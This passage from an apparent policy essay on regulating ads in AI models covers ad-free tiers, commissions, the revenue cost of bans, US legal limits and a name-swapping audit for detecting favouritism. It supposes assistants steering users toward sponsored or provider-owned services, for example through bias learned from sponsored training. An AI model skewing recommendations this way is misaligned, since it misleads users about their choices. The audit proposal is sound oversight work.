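However, an ad-free tier mainly protects people who can pay for it. OpenAI lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. A regulator could require every ad-supported assistant to offer the same choice and to leave those users enough messages for ordinary use. Some people would still keep the ads because they needed more messages, so this option would work best as a supplement to limits on paid influence.

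The label "ad-free" can also mislead subscribers. A subscriber sees no Hilton ad, but the provider may still earn a commission when the subscriber books a room, and paying for the subscription wouldn't remove any bias the model learned in training. A regulator could require any tier sold as ad-free to be free of commissions and sponsored training as well.

### Free access, useful ads and the provider's own shop

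The cost of a rule depends on how much advertising it removes. OpenAI earns about 83 cents a year in advertising revenue per weekly user. If a ban on ads near health and money questions cut that revenue by a tenth, OpenAI would lose about 8 cents per user a year, which seems unlikely to end the free service. The loss would grow with advertising revenue, and providers that depend entirely on commissions would lose much more from a ban on paid influence.

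Bans are also more likely than disclosure rules to fail in US courts, which generally accept a duty to state facts more readily than a ban on truthful advertising. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from consumer and privacy groups, that they drafted it with recent industry lawsuits in mind. A ban on secretly paid recommendations should be relatively safe from legal challenge because such recommendations mislead people, but a ban on clearly labelled ones would be easier to challenge, even though the label may do little to protect users.

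No rule about advertisers' payments would stop a provider from favouring its own shop, and a strict ban on those payments could make this more tempting. After the UK banned commissions on fund platforms, the platforms favoured their own funds more in their lists. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest technology companies from favouring their own products in rankings on the services it covers, but those might not include assistants. Hogan Lovells concludes that none of the EU rules it considered, including competition and consumer law, fully addresses the risks of AI agents.

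An auditor could test for this kind of favouritism by swapping names. The assistant would repeatedly compare the same booking services, including one owned by its provider, with the same prices and terms each time. In half the runs, the provider's service and a competitor's would swap names. If the assistant recommended whichever service had the provider's name, that would be evidence of favouritism, even though nobody had paid for an ad.
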